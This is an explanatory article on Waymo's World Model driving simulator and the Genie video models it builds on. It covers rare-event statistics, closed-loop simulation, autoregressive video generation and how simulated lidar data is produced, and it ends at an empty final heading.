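# The Waymo World Model, a driving simulator built on Genie 3

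## Driving simulators, rare events and Waymo's announcement of February 2026

The Waymo World Model is a driving simulator that generates artificial road scenes, along with the camera images and laser measurements that a self-driving car would record in them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, announced it on 6 February 2026. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose model that generates interactive video, to driving. Genie 3 comes from Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Researchers use the term "world model" for any learned model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions, which in this case are those of a car.

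The simulator's main purpose is to supply rare events, which the industry calls the long tail: driving situations too infrequent to collect in quantity on the road. Waymo announced the simulator in a blog post with a series of short clips, most of which show such events. Some show weather and disasters, including light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, palm trees along a snow-covered street, a drive out of a fire, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Others show dangerous traffic, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, or a vehicle with furniture balanced on top. The clips also show an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. One clip begins as a replay of a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and switches to generated images partway through.

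Other, more everyday clips show the same street at different hours and in different weather, some longer drives through busy neighbourhoods, and scenes the model made from ordinary video from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Engineers can control a scene with a text description, a layout of the road and its traffic, or the simulated car's driving inputs.

The post contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder pointed out in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. When it was published, US safety agencies were investigating Waymo cars that had failed to stop for school buses in Austin, and a power cut had disrupted the San Francisco service in December. According to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), a Waymo spokeswoman declined to comment on whether the company had simulated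 either situation, but said that the model "can simulate virtually any scene". She described simulation as just one of the tools Waymo uses to prepare its cars and check their safety.

### The Waymo Driver, and what it needs from a simulator

Waymo calls its automated driving system, including the software and sensors, the Waymo Driver. The same system goes into different vehicles. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Sundar Pichai (2026) told investors that the sixth generation had begun carrying public riders in a new vehicle, Ojai.

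The system's three main kinds of sensor are cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which the software needs to read signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Many thousands of these readings form a point cloud, a set of 3D points that traces the surfaces around the car. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It measures speed well and works through the rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai argued that no single sensor can replace the combination.

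The software combines these readings with a detailed stored map, identifies the objects around the car and plans a path. The driving policy is the part that turns what the car senses into a planned path. A separate software layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

This makes a simulator harder to build than a video generator. A convincing video of an elephant tests only the part of the driving system that uses camera images. To test the rest, the simulator must also produce lidar readings that show the elephant in the same place at the same moment, in the format of Waymo's sensors. The Waymo World Model produces camera and lidar data, but the announcement does not mention radar.

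Engineers use such data both to train driving software and to test it. In training, an algorithm adjusts the software's internal parameters over many examples so that it drives better on them. During testing, the software stays fixed and the engineers count its mistakes. The test scenes should differ from the training scenes, because software can do well on the exact scenes it trained on without having learned to handle the general situation. For example, software trained on fifty simulated elephants should be tested on a new one, and preferably on a loose horse as well.

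Waymo cites tens of billions of simulated miles, far more than people could review, so it uses an AI system called the Waymo Critic to look for bad driving in simulation and on the road. The Critic checks whether the driving is safe and legal, and also looks for smaller problems such as uncomfortable braking.

### Four ways to simulate a drive

The simplest method is log replay. Engineers run a new version of the software on the recording of a real drive and compare its decisions with what the car did. The sensor data are real, so engineers don't have to ask whether they look right. But the recording contains only what happened, seen from where the car was, and the other road users in it cannot react if the new software drives differently.

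Hand-built virtual worlds use the technology of video games. Artists model the streets, vehicles and people, and programmers write the rules for how they move. CARLA, a free simulator that researchers released in 2017, works this way. To add an elephant to such a world, somebody has to model it, animate its walk and work out how its skin reflects a laser pulse. The images also tend to look a little artificial, and software that works well with them may behave differently on a real street. This difference is called the simulation-to-reality gap, and every kind of simulator has it to some degree.

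Scene reconstruction also starts from recordings, but turns them into a 3D copy of the place. A common technique is Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs. The simulated car can then move a lane to the left and get a new view that still looks like the real street. The picture degrades if the car strays too far from the route of the original drive, and the method can't reconstruct a place where nobody has driven yet.

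A learned generative model produces new sensor data directly, so nobody has to model the scene by hand or record the place. It has learned from large amounts of video and sensor data what scenes look like and how they change. One sentence of text is now enough to produce the elephant, but nobody has checked its size or gait. The Waymo World Model is a model of this kind, though in practice the methods are freely combined, and a generated scene can begin from a real recording, as Waymo's wrong-way clip does.

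### Open and closed loops

Simulators differ in where the scene comes from and in whether the software's actions affect it. In log replay they don't, so engineers also call it open-loop simulation. In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change what happens and what it senses next.

Waymo gives the example of a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Suppose this happened to a Waymo car, which braked, and the engineers have the recording. They want to know how a new version of the software would handle the same situation, and the new version changes lanes instead of braking.

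In a replay, the recording stays the same even if the simulated car changes lanes where the real car braked. The camera images still show the road from the original lane. The driver behind, who slowed down because the Waymo car did, still slows down, although the lane ahead is now empty. A car in the next lane drives through the spot that the simulated car has moved into. Its driver might well have made room, so the replay can't show whether the two cars would really have crashed. It can also miss a crash that the lane change would have caused further down the road.

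In a closed loop, the simulator runs the same event in small steps, many times a second. At each step, the driving software uses the current sensor data to choose how to steer and brake. The simulator then moves the car, works out how the surrounding drivers respond, and produces sensor data from the car's new position for the next step. If the Waymo car changes lanes, the driver in that lane can brake, honk, or refuse to give way. A closed loop can therefore test how other drivers might respond to the car's actions, but how realistic the result is depends on how well the simulator imitates those drivers.

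A simulation can be closed-loop for the sensors but open-loop for the traffic. For example, a reconstructed street can give the car correct new views as it moves while the other vehicles still follow their recorded tracks.

Closed loops also matter for training. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. This cannot work in a replay, where the software's actions don't change the outcome.

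### Waymo's earlier simulators

Waymo had been simulating on a large scale for about a decade before the World Model. Its early simulator, Carcraft, became widely known in 2017 through Alexis Madrigal's article in *The Atlantic*. It began as a way to play back scenes from the road and grew into a virtual world in which some 25,000 simulated cars drove about eight million miles a day. Engineers would take one awkward encounter and vary the speeds and positions of the other vehicles to create thousands of versions of it. Carcraft mostly skipped the sensors and gave the driving software a pedestrian's position directly, so the software did not have to find the pedestrian in an image. In 2021 Waymo introduced SimulationCity, which could simulate whole journeys and imitate details such as raindrops on a sensor or glare from a low sun. In 2023 it released Waymax, a free simulator for outside researchers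 that can run very large numbers of scenes quickly on AI chips. Waymax represents cars and people as plain boxes on a map, so researchers can use it to study driving decisions but not to test whether a car would recognise an unusual sight such as a lion.

### Why driving more does not supply rare events

Waymo's cars drive a great many miles, but arithmetic shows that they would still take a long time to encounter every kind of rare event.

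Suppose that an event happens on average once in every billion miles, and that a fleet drives 200 million miles, which was roughly Waymo's total at the time of the announcement. The expected number of encounters is 200 million divided by one billion, or 0.2. If encounters occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of this sort, and the chance of having none at all is e^(−0.2), about 82%. The chance of at least one is what remains:

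1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

A fleet can encounter rare events often and still have no recording of most kinds. If there were a thousand kinds of event, each with that same frequency of one in a billion miles, one of them would occur about once every million miles. A fleet of Waymo's size would encounter one several times a week. Yet after 200 million miles, it would have encountered only about 180 of the thousand kinds and would have no recording of the other 820.

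Waymo's count of miles driven without a human driver had risen to 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported at the end of October that the total had passed 300 million. At 300 million miles, the chance of at least one encounter rises from 18% to 26%. The fleet would need to drive about three billion miles for that chance to reach 95%.

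Waymo has said it adds more than 4 million miles a week. Its running totals are consistent with roughly that pace. The total was 220.6 million miles at the end of March and grew by about 51 million over the next three months, or 3.9 million a week. At 4 million a week, three billion miles would take more than 14 years.

Engineers would also want more than one example of the event. Collecting a hundred, some for training and some for testing, would be expected to take a hundred billion miles of driving, or about 480 years at the same pace.

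The service is growing fast, which changes how often its cars can expect to meet rare events, though less than one might hope. In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by the end of October it operated in 15 US cities and had 15 more on its list (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app in mid-October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles there had no rider aboard. Those miles cost the company money, but an empty car is as likely to come across a loose animal as a full one. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course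 for a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car continues to cover about a thousand miles a week, the larger fleet will drive a billion miles in roughly a year. It would then encounter the one-in-a-billion event about once a year, but collecting the hundred examples would still take most of a century.

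Assuming a steady rate makes real driving look like a better source of data than it is, because the frequency of many rare events depends on the place. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's count, and the rest come from Austin and Atlanta. None of these is a good place to learn about driving in snow. A hazard that is almost unknown in Phoenix may be routine in a city that Waymo enters next year, and the company will want its cars to be ready for it before they have driven any miles there.

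In simulation, engineers choose how often an event occurs. They can start every run a few seconds before a truck appears across the road, and in the next run they can move the truck or add rain. Simulated miles can therefore make up for the shortage of real ones, provided that the simulator can depict the event. A learned simulator trained only on a fleet's recordings has little basis for depicting what the fleet never recorded, and according to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry are trained only on their developers' own road data. Waymo says it built on Genie 3 because that model had already been trained on an extremely large and varied collection of videos, which shows far more than Waymo's cars have ever driven past.

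## Genie 3, the video model the simulator is built on

A simulator has to generate each new frame based on what its user does, but almost no video on the internet comes with a record of what anyone did. Genie 3 belongs to a series of DeepMind models that address this problem. DeepMind published far more detail about the first model than about its successors, so the mechanism is easiest to follow in that one.

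### Inferring the controls from video

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a scrolling scene. The video was 160 by 90 pixels at ten frames a second, and the data did not include the players' button presses. The model consists of a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model.

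The video tokenizer compresses each frame by replacing every patch of four by four pixels with one of 1,024 possible codes, or tokens. The frame becomes a grid of roughly 900 whole numbers, which a decoder can turn back into a picture.

The latent action model supplies the missing controls. In training, an encoder receives all the frames up to some moment, plus the next frame, and chooses one of eight codes to describe what changed. A decoder then receives the earlier frames and the code, and tries to reproduce the next frame. The earlier frames already show the scenery and most of the motion, but not the player's decision to jump, so training pushes the encoder to use its codes for changes of that sort. Afterwards the engineers throw away the encoder and decoder and keep only the codes for a player to choose from. Nobody can tell in advance what a particular code will do, but each one turned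 out to have the same effect from one scene to the next. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller.

The dynamics model predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of the frames so far and the chosen action. It starts with a blank grid and fills it in over 25 rounds. The tokenizer's decoder turns the finished grid into a picture, the player chooses another action, and the cycle repeats.

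To check that the codes really controlled something, the team generated a frame four steps into a clip in two ways, once with the actions inferred from the real clip and once with random actions. They compared both with the real frame:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred actions) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random actions)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a standard measure, in decibels, of how closely two images match. The difference would be zero if the codes had no effect. It was 1.91 on the platform games. In a version whose latent action model worked from tokens instead of raw pixels, it fell to 1.33, which suggests that the compression lost some of the motion.

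The same method worked on video of robot arms, where the codes came to mean movements such as down, up and left. Driving footage might suit it less well. On a busy road, the change hardest to predict from earlier frames may be another car pulling out rather than anything the filming car's driver did, and a set of eight codes could easily mix the two up. A company that records its own drives can avoid this problem because it also has the steering and braking data. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes GenieRedux, a reconstruction of Genie from its published specifications. One variant uses the agent's real actions instead of inferred ones.

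The finished Genie had 10.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and ran at about one frame a second. It could use only the previous 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, so it had no record of anything that had been out of view for two seconds.

### Genie 2, diffusion and autoregressive generation

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, December 2024) moved from flat platform games to three-dimensional scenes. A user supplies one image and then steers with a keyboard and mouse. Different key presses from the same first image lead to different continuations, which is the basic requirement for counterfactual simulation, where a situation is rerun with something changed.

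Genie 2 also generates its frames by a different method, diffusion. To train a diffusion model, engineers take a real image, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have the network estimate the noise. In a common version, the noisy image is

x_s = √(1 − s) · x + √s · ε,

where x is the real image, ε is the noise, and s runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network receives x_s and s, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate of ε and the true value. A network that can do this at every level of noise can also produce new images. It starts from pure noise, estimates and removes a little of it, and repeats the step until a clean picture is left. Genie 2 does this with compressed frames, because full-size ones would take much more computing.

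The user's action enters as an extra input to the network. To strengthen its effect, Parker-Holder and colleagues used a technique with the unhelpful name of classifier-free guidance. The network makes one estimate with the action and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without action + w · (estimate with action − estimate without action)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate. A larger w strengthens the effect of pressing the left key but may make the picture look unnatural.

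Diffusion produces a single frame. The sequence comes from autoregressive generation, in which each step depends on the ones already produced. In symbols, the probability of a whole video, given the user's actions, is a product with one factor per frame:

p(x₁, …, x_T | actions) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂) · …

Language models generate text in the same way, one token after another. Most video generators produce all the frames of a clip together. This lets them make the beginning consistent with the end, but they can't accept a new steering command halfway through because the rest of the clip already exists. Parker-Holder says in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* that Genie is therefore "more of a language model than a classic video model".

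Genie 2 could keep a scene consistent for up to a minute, though most of DeepMind's examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, it often broke down well before a minute. DeepMind's clips came from a slow, full-quality version. A distilled version, trained to imitate the full one with less computation, ran in real time but looked worse.

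### Why errors build up

DeepMind published a few of Genie 2's failures alongside its successes. In one, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. A model that generates video frame by frame is prone to such errors because each frame it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

In the usual form of training, the model predicts each frame from real earlier frames. When it runs on its own, it predicts from frames it has generated, which are slightly wrong. For example, a lane marking might wobble faintly. The training videos contained no wobbling lane markings, so the model's next prediction is likely to be a bit worse than usual, and the one after that starts from a picture with two faults.

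A simplified calculation shows how much depends on what happens to an inherited error. Suppose that each frame adds a new error of size d and multiplies the existing error by a factor g:

error in next frame = g · (error in this frame) + d

At 24 frames a second, a minute of video has 1,440 frames. If g is exactly 1, the errors add up to 1,440d after a minute. If g is 0.99, the model corrects a little of the earlier error in each frame, and the total never exceeds 100d. If g is 1.005, the total passes 260,000d, and the picture will have become unusable long before then. A tiny change in how the model handles a flawed input can therefore determine whether the video stays usable for ten seconds or several minutes. This is why some developers train a model partly on its own output, as Nvidia did for its driving simulator OmniDreams.

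Some errors aren't visible in any single frame. If a parked car turns from grey to blue while a bus hides it, each frame is still a realistic picture of a street, so a process that corrects blurred or distorted images has nothing to correct.

### What Genie 3 can do

DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) gives the model's resolution as 720p, usually 1,280 by 720 pixels, and its speed as 24 frames a second. A later Google DeepMind page, *Create your own worlds*, gives the speed as 20 to 24 frames a second. Each frame has 64 times as many pixels as the frames Bruce and colleagues used to train the first Genie. Scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can reproduce things that left the view up to about a minute earlier. In one demonstration, trees beside a Greek temple look the same each time the camera turns back to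 them.

At that speed the model has about 42 milliseconds per frame to process the user's latest command and refer back to whatever is relevant in the frames already generated, which accumulate as the run continues. For the public version, the command also has to travel over the internet to Google's data centre and the picture has to travel back. Driving software in a simulator can wait for its next frame, so a slow model would mainly cost Waymo more money.

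Genie 3 also introduced what DeepMind calls promptable world events. Users of earlier versions could describe a scene or supply an image of it at the start, and then move around in it. With Genie 3, they can also type further descriptions while the scene is running, to change the weather or add an object or a character. An engineer could let a simulated car drive in ordinary traffic and then put an elephant on the road, to test whether the driving software notices and responds to an animal that wasn't there when the run began.

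Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limits of Genie 3. One is that users and AI agents can directly perform only a narrow range of actions. This hardly matters for a car, which can only steer, speed up and slow down. Another is that the model can run for only a few minutes, but most dangerous encounters on the road are much shorter.

The other three are bigger problems for a driving simulator. The model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Since May 2026 users have been able to start from Google Street View images of places in the United States, but everything beyond the starting view is still made up. Legible text often appears only if the user's description includes it, so a road sign missing from the description may come out as gibberish. Accurately modelling several independent agents that interact, as they do at a busy junction, remains "an ongoing research challenge",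 according to DeepMind. Heise online also reported in May 2026 that the model still couldn't generate moving people, sound or 4K resolution.

These are limits of the general-purpose model. Waymo trained its version further on driving data, which may well have reduced some of them. The garbled road signs are most plausibly among those, since real drives include many legible signs.

### What DeepMind has not published

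The launch post for Genie 3 doesn't give the number of parameters or describe the training data or network design. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge noted at the time that no paper was out. *Genie 3* (Ball and Spencer, 2025), the abstract of a talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, repeats the launch figures for resolution and speed.

The post says that Genie 3 is autoregressive but not whether it uses diffusion. It probably does, since Genie 2 did and many of the same people built both, but this is a guess. It's also unclear how DeepMind got from Genie 2's typical 10 to 20 seconds to several minutes, which is perhaps the most useful thing to know for a simulator. Outside researchers can only try out the finished Genie 3, whereas they could rebuild the first Genie from its paper and look for weaknesses.

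The missing description of the training data matters especially for Waymo, which chose Genie 3 for the variety of that data. Outsiders can't tell whether the videos included many elephants near roads or only elephants in zoos and nature films. Zoo and nature footage alone would teach the model well what elephants look like, but much less about how they behave in front of a car.

### Pictures without a stored scene

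Genie 3 works out each new frame from the earlier frames, the description and the user's actions. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Fruchter explains that the model simulates everything itself, with no game engine running in the background. A video game draws the picture from a list of everything in its world, with positions and shapes, and Gaussian splatting draws each view from a stored 3D copy, but Genie 3 has neither.

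Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the game Minecraft, was an early example of this frame-by-frame approach. Willison (2024) noticed that if the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground and then looked level again, a new world had replaced the old one. A frame full of blue sky contains no information about the landscape below it, and Oasis had no other source for that information.

Genie 3 avoids the worst of this by referring back to a much longer stretch of earlier frames. DeepMind calls the model's consistency "an emergent capability", meaning it developed in training without engineers building in a 3D map. The network might still form something like a map internally, but nobody can look up the parked van's position in a file, and no rule guarantees that the van will stay there.

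*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) illustrates the difference with a locked door. A game engine stores the fact that the door is locked, so it stays locked while the player is elsewhere. A model like Genie has to generate the door again when the player returns, and whether it is still locked depends on how well the model uses what it has kept of the earlier frames.

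A memory of about a minute may be less limiting for driving than it sounds, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers half a mile in that time and seldom turns back to see the same street again. Keeping track of people who are briefly hidden is a harder test. If a child walks behind a parked van and is out of sight for two seconds, the child should come out on the other side at the same walking pace. Much of defensive driving is about such hidden people. If the child fails to reappear, software that slowed down will seem to have been too cautious, and training on many such scenes could teach it not to slow down.

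The results are also harder to score without a stored scene. In a hand-built virtual world, the simulator can calculate that the car passed 80 centimetres from the cyclist. With generated video, somebody has to estimate that distance from the pictures, or the model has to generate distances too, as Waymo's version does as lidar readings.

A reason to accept these drawbacks is that a model that generates every frame from scratch can change anything in the scene, including how light falls on wet asphalt after a flood. With a reconstructed street, engineers have to alter the reconstruction or add something on top to show flooding or smoke.

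### Genie 4

DeepMind released a preview of Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The greatest improvement is in its people, who move more naturally, react to their surroundings, and respond to typed instructions during a run, according to DeepMind staff quoted in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026). The model also generates sound for the first time, including speech. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that a single model predicts the sound and the picture together. It adds that DeepMind's researchers describe the whole system as a hybrid of a language model and a diffusion model, which is more direct about the design than anything in the Genie 3 launch post.

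The language model in this pairing, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plans events and monitors the frames as they appear. If a kitchen stove catches fire, for example, Gemini is meant to ensure that smoke comes next and then the sprinklers. It breaks a request into steps, checks that each one has happened, and changes the plan if the user interferes. Another Google model, the video generator Gemini Omni, helps keep the appearance and behaviour of things realistic.

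A planner of this kind could help stage a complicated road accident, but it could also distort a test. If an engineer asks for a near miss and the planner keeps adjusting the scene until one occurs, the result no longer depends only on how the car drove.

Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a Genie 4 scene lasts up to two minutes and calls this double Genie 3's limit, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page puts continuous interaction at around a minute. Neither is longer than the "few minutes" DeepMind gave for Genie 3 at its launch. Gangwar seems to be comparing Genie 4 with the public trial version of Genie 3, so Genie 4 has not clearly improved on Genie 3's best figure.

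Drift is also still a problem. DeepMind acknowledges that visual details can shift over time and that objects can change or disappear while out of view. This gets worse in longer runs, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around a lot. Popular AI collected examples that viewers had spotted in the launch videos. In one, a castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds. In another, a motorcyclist gains a helmet, although the published prompt had asked for a rider without one. Nobody has counted how often these errors occur, and DeepMind had chosen and shortened these clips for the launch. The page also repeats three of the older limits that matter most for traffic: interactions between independent agents, real places and legible text.

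DeepMind's page for Genie 4 mentions robotics, film-making and education as possible uses but not Waymo or driving, and the launch coverage by Deutscher, Gangwar and 虎嗅网 doesn't report that Waymo has switched to it from Genie 3. Switching would probably require Waymo to repeat much of the work of adapting the model to its own cars, because Genie 4 produces pictures and sound but no lidar data.

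## How the Waymo World Model produces camera and lidar data

Waymo shows its simulated elephant as both a video clip and a point cloud that readers can rotate. The point cloud is harder to explain than the video. Any good video generator can draw an elephant, but Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned one with lidar, and hardly anyone else has either.

Waymo attributes this ability to two stages of training. In pre-training, Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a large collection of videos, the source of the elephant. Post-training adapts a general model to a particular task. Waymo says its post-training transfers Genie 3's knowledge from flat video into 3D lidar outputs "unique to Waymo's hardware suite". The announcement spends one sentence on this step, so outsiders have to infer the rest from how lidar works and from models whose developers have published more.

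The camera images need adapting too. Genie 3 generates a single view, but a Waymo car has cameras facing in every direction. A still in The Decoder's article shows several camera views and a point cloud generated from one dashcam video of Arches National Park. When the elephant walks from the front camera's view into a side camera's, the side image must show the same animal at the same point in its stride. The images may also need far more detail. According to Waymo (2026), the cameras on its sixth-generation cars have 17 megapixels, about 18 times as many pixels as a Genie 3 frame. The company hasn't said what resolution the World Model generates.

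### Size and distance

A camera records the direction that light came from but not how far it travelled. In the simplest model of a camera,

height in the picture = f · H / Z,

where H is the object's real height, Z is its distance, and f is a constant of the lens, measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, an elephant 3 metres tall and 20 metres away is 150 pixels high. So is an elephant 6 metres tall and 40 metres away. A convincing video can leave open which of the two it shows. Lidar data can't, because the simulator has to generate a definite distance.

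The road helps to tell the two apart. If the camera is 2 metres above a flat road, the nearer elephant's feet appear 100 pixels below the horizon and the farther one's only 50. This works only if the camera's height is known. If every length in the scene doubles, including the camera's height, the farther elephant's feet also appear 100 pixels below the horizon. Internet videos are shot from dashboards, drones, tripods and hands, mostly at unrecorded heights. Waymo's cameras have fixed positions on each type of car, so a model trained on Waymo's own drives could learn how position in the picture relates to distance in metres.

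The car's speed is another clue to distance. If a car moving at 10 metres a second starts 20 metres from a standing elephant, it halves the distance in one second, and the elephant doubles in size in the picture. If the car starts 40 metres away, the elephant grows by only a third. Either clue can be missing. A flood can hide the road and the elephant's feet, and when the car is stopped, the elephant stays the same size in the picture.

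Waymo may not depend on such clues. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published two months before the World Model announcement, shows camera and lidar data that its models generated from a compact description of a scene, which can include objects, their attributes and the road layout. If such a description gave the elephant's position and size, its distance would be set before the model generated any sensor data. It isn't clear whether the World Model first makes a description like this when an engineer only types a sentence about an elephant.

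### The range image

Many developers of generative models store lidar data as a range image, a grid in which each cell holds the distance measured in one beam direction. The rows represent elevation, the beam's angle above or below the horizontal, and the columns represent azimuth, its angle to the left or right. For the main roof lidar in the data Waymo has released to researchers, the grid has 64 rows and 2,650 columns, according to *CrossLiDAR* (2026), for a total of 169,600 cells per full turn of the sensor. Because the grid is structured like a picture, developers can reuse much of the technology of video generation.

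Che, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Into the LidarVerse*, describe a lidar simulator from Nvidia and give the standard conversion from a cell to a point in space. For a distance r, azimuth θ and elevation φ,

x = r · cos φ · cos θ
y = r · cos φ · sin θ
z = r · sin φ

Here x points forward from the sensor, y to the left and z up. Suppose that a cell at azimuth 10° and elevation −2° holds the value 20 metres:

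x = 20 × 0.9994 × 0.9848 ≈ 19.7
y = 20 × 0.9994 × 0.1736 ≈ 3.5
z = 20 × (−0.0349) ≈ −0.7

The pulse hit something 19.7 metres ahead, 3.5 metres to the left and 0.7 metres below the sensor. If the sensor is 2 metres above the road, the point is 1.3 metres above the ground, which would be about right for the upper part of an elephant's leg. If the model had generated a distance of 40 metres instead, all three coordinates would double, and the point would be farther out along the same line of sight.

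The elephant's outline in the range image does not show its size either. An elephant 5 metres long, side-on at 20 metres, covers about 105 columns. An elephant twice as long at twice the distance covers the same number of columns, and only the numbers in the cells differ.

Many cells have no distance because the pulse sent in that direction never returned. It may have passed over the elephant's back into the sky, or a puddle may have reflected it away from the car. A zero in those cells would mean an object touching the sensor, so Che and colleagues use a separate grid, the validity mask, with a 1 for every direction that gave a return and a 0 for the others.

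Tools made for colour video also handle the edges of objects badly in range images. Many of them compress a picture by blending neighbouring pixels. If an elephant's grey ear blends slightly into a brown wall behind it, the edge looks soft. In a range image, the ear might be at 20 metres and the wall at 60, and an even blend of the two is a point at 40 metres, where there is no object. Che and colleagues use a network that weights each neighbouring cell according to its content instead of using a fixed blend. *HelloWorld* (2026) keeps a standard video compressor but adds training constraints against such in-between distances.

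*Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Waymo and Google DeepMind, uses four values for each cell of lidar data: distance, validity, intensity and elongation. Intensity is the amount of light that came back. Lane paint returns more than asphalt, and road signs return so much that they can distort the points around them. Waymo says its sixth-generation lidar avoids this distortion, so a simulator trained on data from the older sensor might reproduce a fault that the new cars don't have. Elongation measures how much the pulse has spread out in time, as it may after hitting a steeply slanted surface or passing through fog.

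A pulse can also return twice if part of it hits the elephant's ear and the rest hits the wall. Waymo's public dataset includes the first two returns of each pulse (*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, 2019), but a grid with one distance per cell can't store the second.

The lidar sensor typically takes a tenth of a second to make a full turn. At 30 miles an hour the car moves 1.3 metres in that time, so different columns of the scan record the scene from slightly different places. Driving software normally corrects for this. If the simulated data left out the effect of the car's motion, the correction would make straight walls look curved.

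### Learning the link from ordinary drives

A model might not need a lidar scan of an elephant if it has learned a sufficiently general link between how things look and how they appear in lidar. Waymo cars record camera and lidar data together on every ordinary drive. From trucks, hedges, dogs and people in winter coats, a model can learn that solid things stop the beam, that a surface curving away from the car gets farther from one cell to the next, and that near objects hide the ones behind them. An elephant is a large, rounded, matt object on four thick legs, and other things share each of those properties. On the most natural reading of Waymo's claim, the model gets the elephant's shape and movement from pre-training and the distances from post-training, though Waymo hasn't described what it trained on.

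Post-training on ordinary roads alone could also make the model lose some of what it had learned before, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The clips suggest that the model can still generate an elephant, but Waymo selected them and may have left out failures.

*Sensor2Sensor* offers the best public evidence that such a link can be learned. It converts video from a single dashcam into images from eight cameras plus lidar data. It is separate from the Waymo World Model and small, with about 250 million parameters, but seven of the paper's fifteen authors are among the eighteen people Waymo credits with the key work on the World Model. Almost no one has driven with a dashcam and a full set of Waymo sensors at once, so the team made its own training pairs. They built 3D reconstructions of about 100,000 ten-second stretches of Waymo driving (only about 280 hours in total),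 generated the view a dashcam would have had in each, and paired it with the real sensor data. The network has one branch for images and another for lidar, and the two exchange information throughout so that a truck, for example, appears in the same place in the images and the point cloud.

The team then compared the generated lidar with real scans on test drives where the input came from a camera on the car's bumper. They used the Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. Lower scores are better. *Sensor2Sensor* scored 8.68, a 13% improvement on the 10.02 scored by an adapted version of X-Drive, an earlier model. The team reports no unit, so it is hard to say how far off a typical point was.

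The team had no lidar scans to compare with for real dashcam and internet footage, so 26 people ranked the results of three models by realism and by how well they matched the original video. They ranked *Sensor2Sensor*'s lidar first in 68% of dashcam cases and 58% of internet cases, and its images first in 83% of dashcam cases and 85% of internet cases. The lower lidar figure for internet footage may mean that the generated lidar matches the images less closely on unfamiliar material, or just that people find point clouds hard to judge. A rater would probably notice a truck with a bent side but miss one that was two metres too far away.

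Wang and colleagues report that in sequences longer than about 30 seconds, small errors in the lidar geometry can compound until the sensors seem misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also write that scenes invented from scratch, as Waymo's elephant scene was, often contain implausible motion and look too unrealistic for testing driving software, whereas events in real videos actually happened. Their examples are other groups' systems that write scenarios from text, not Waymo's own model. Waymo makes a similar distinction in its announcement, saying that converting real footage gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality". People film elephants on roads in parts of Africa and Asia, so Waymo could start from such a video and use the model to generate only the lidar and the missing camera views.

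### Checking a lidar elephant

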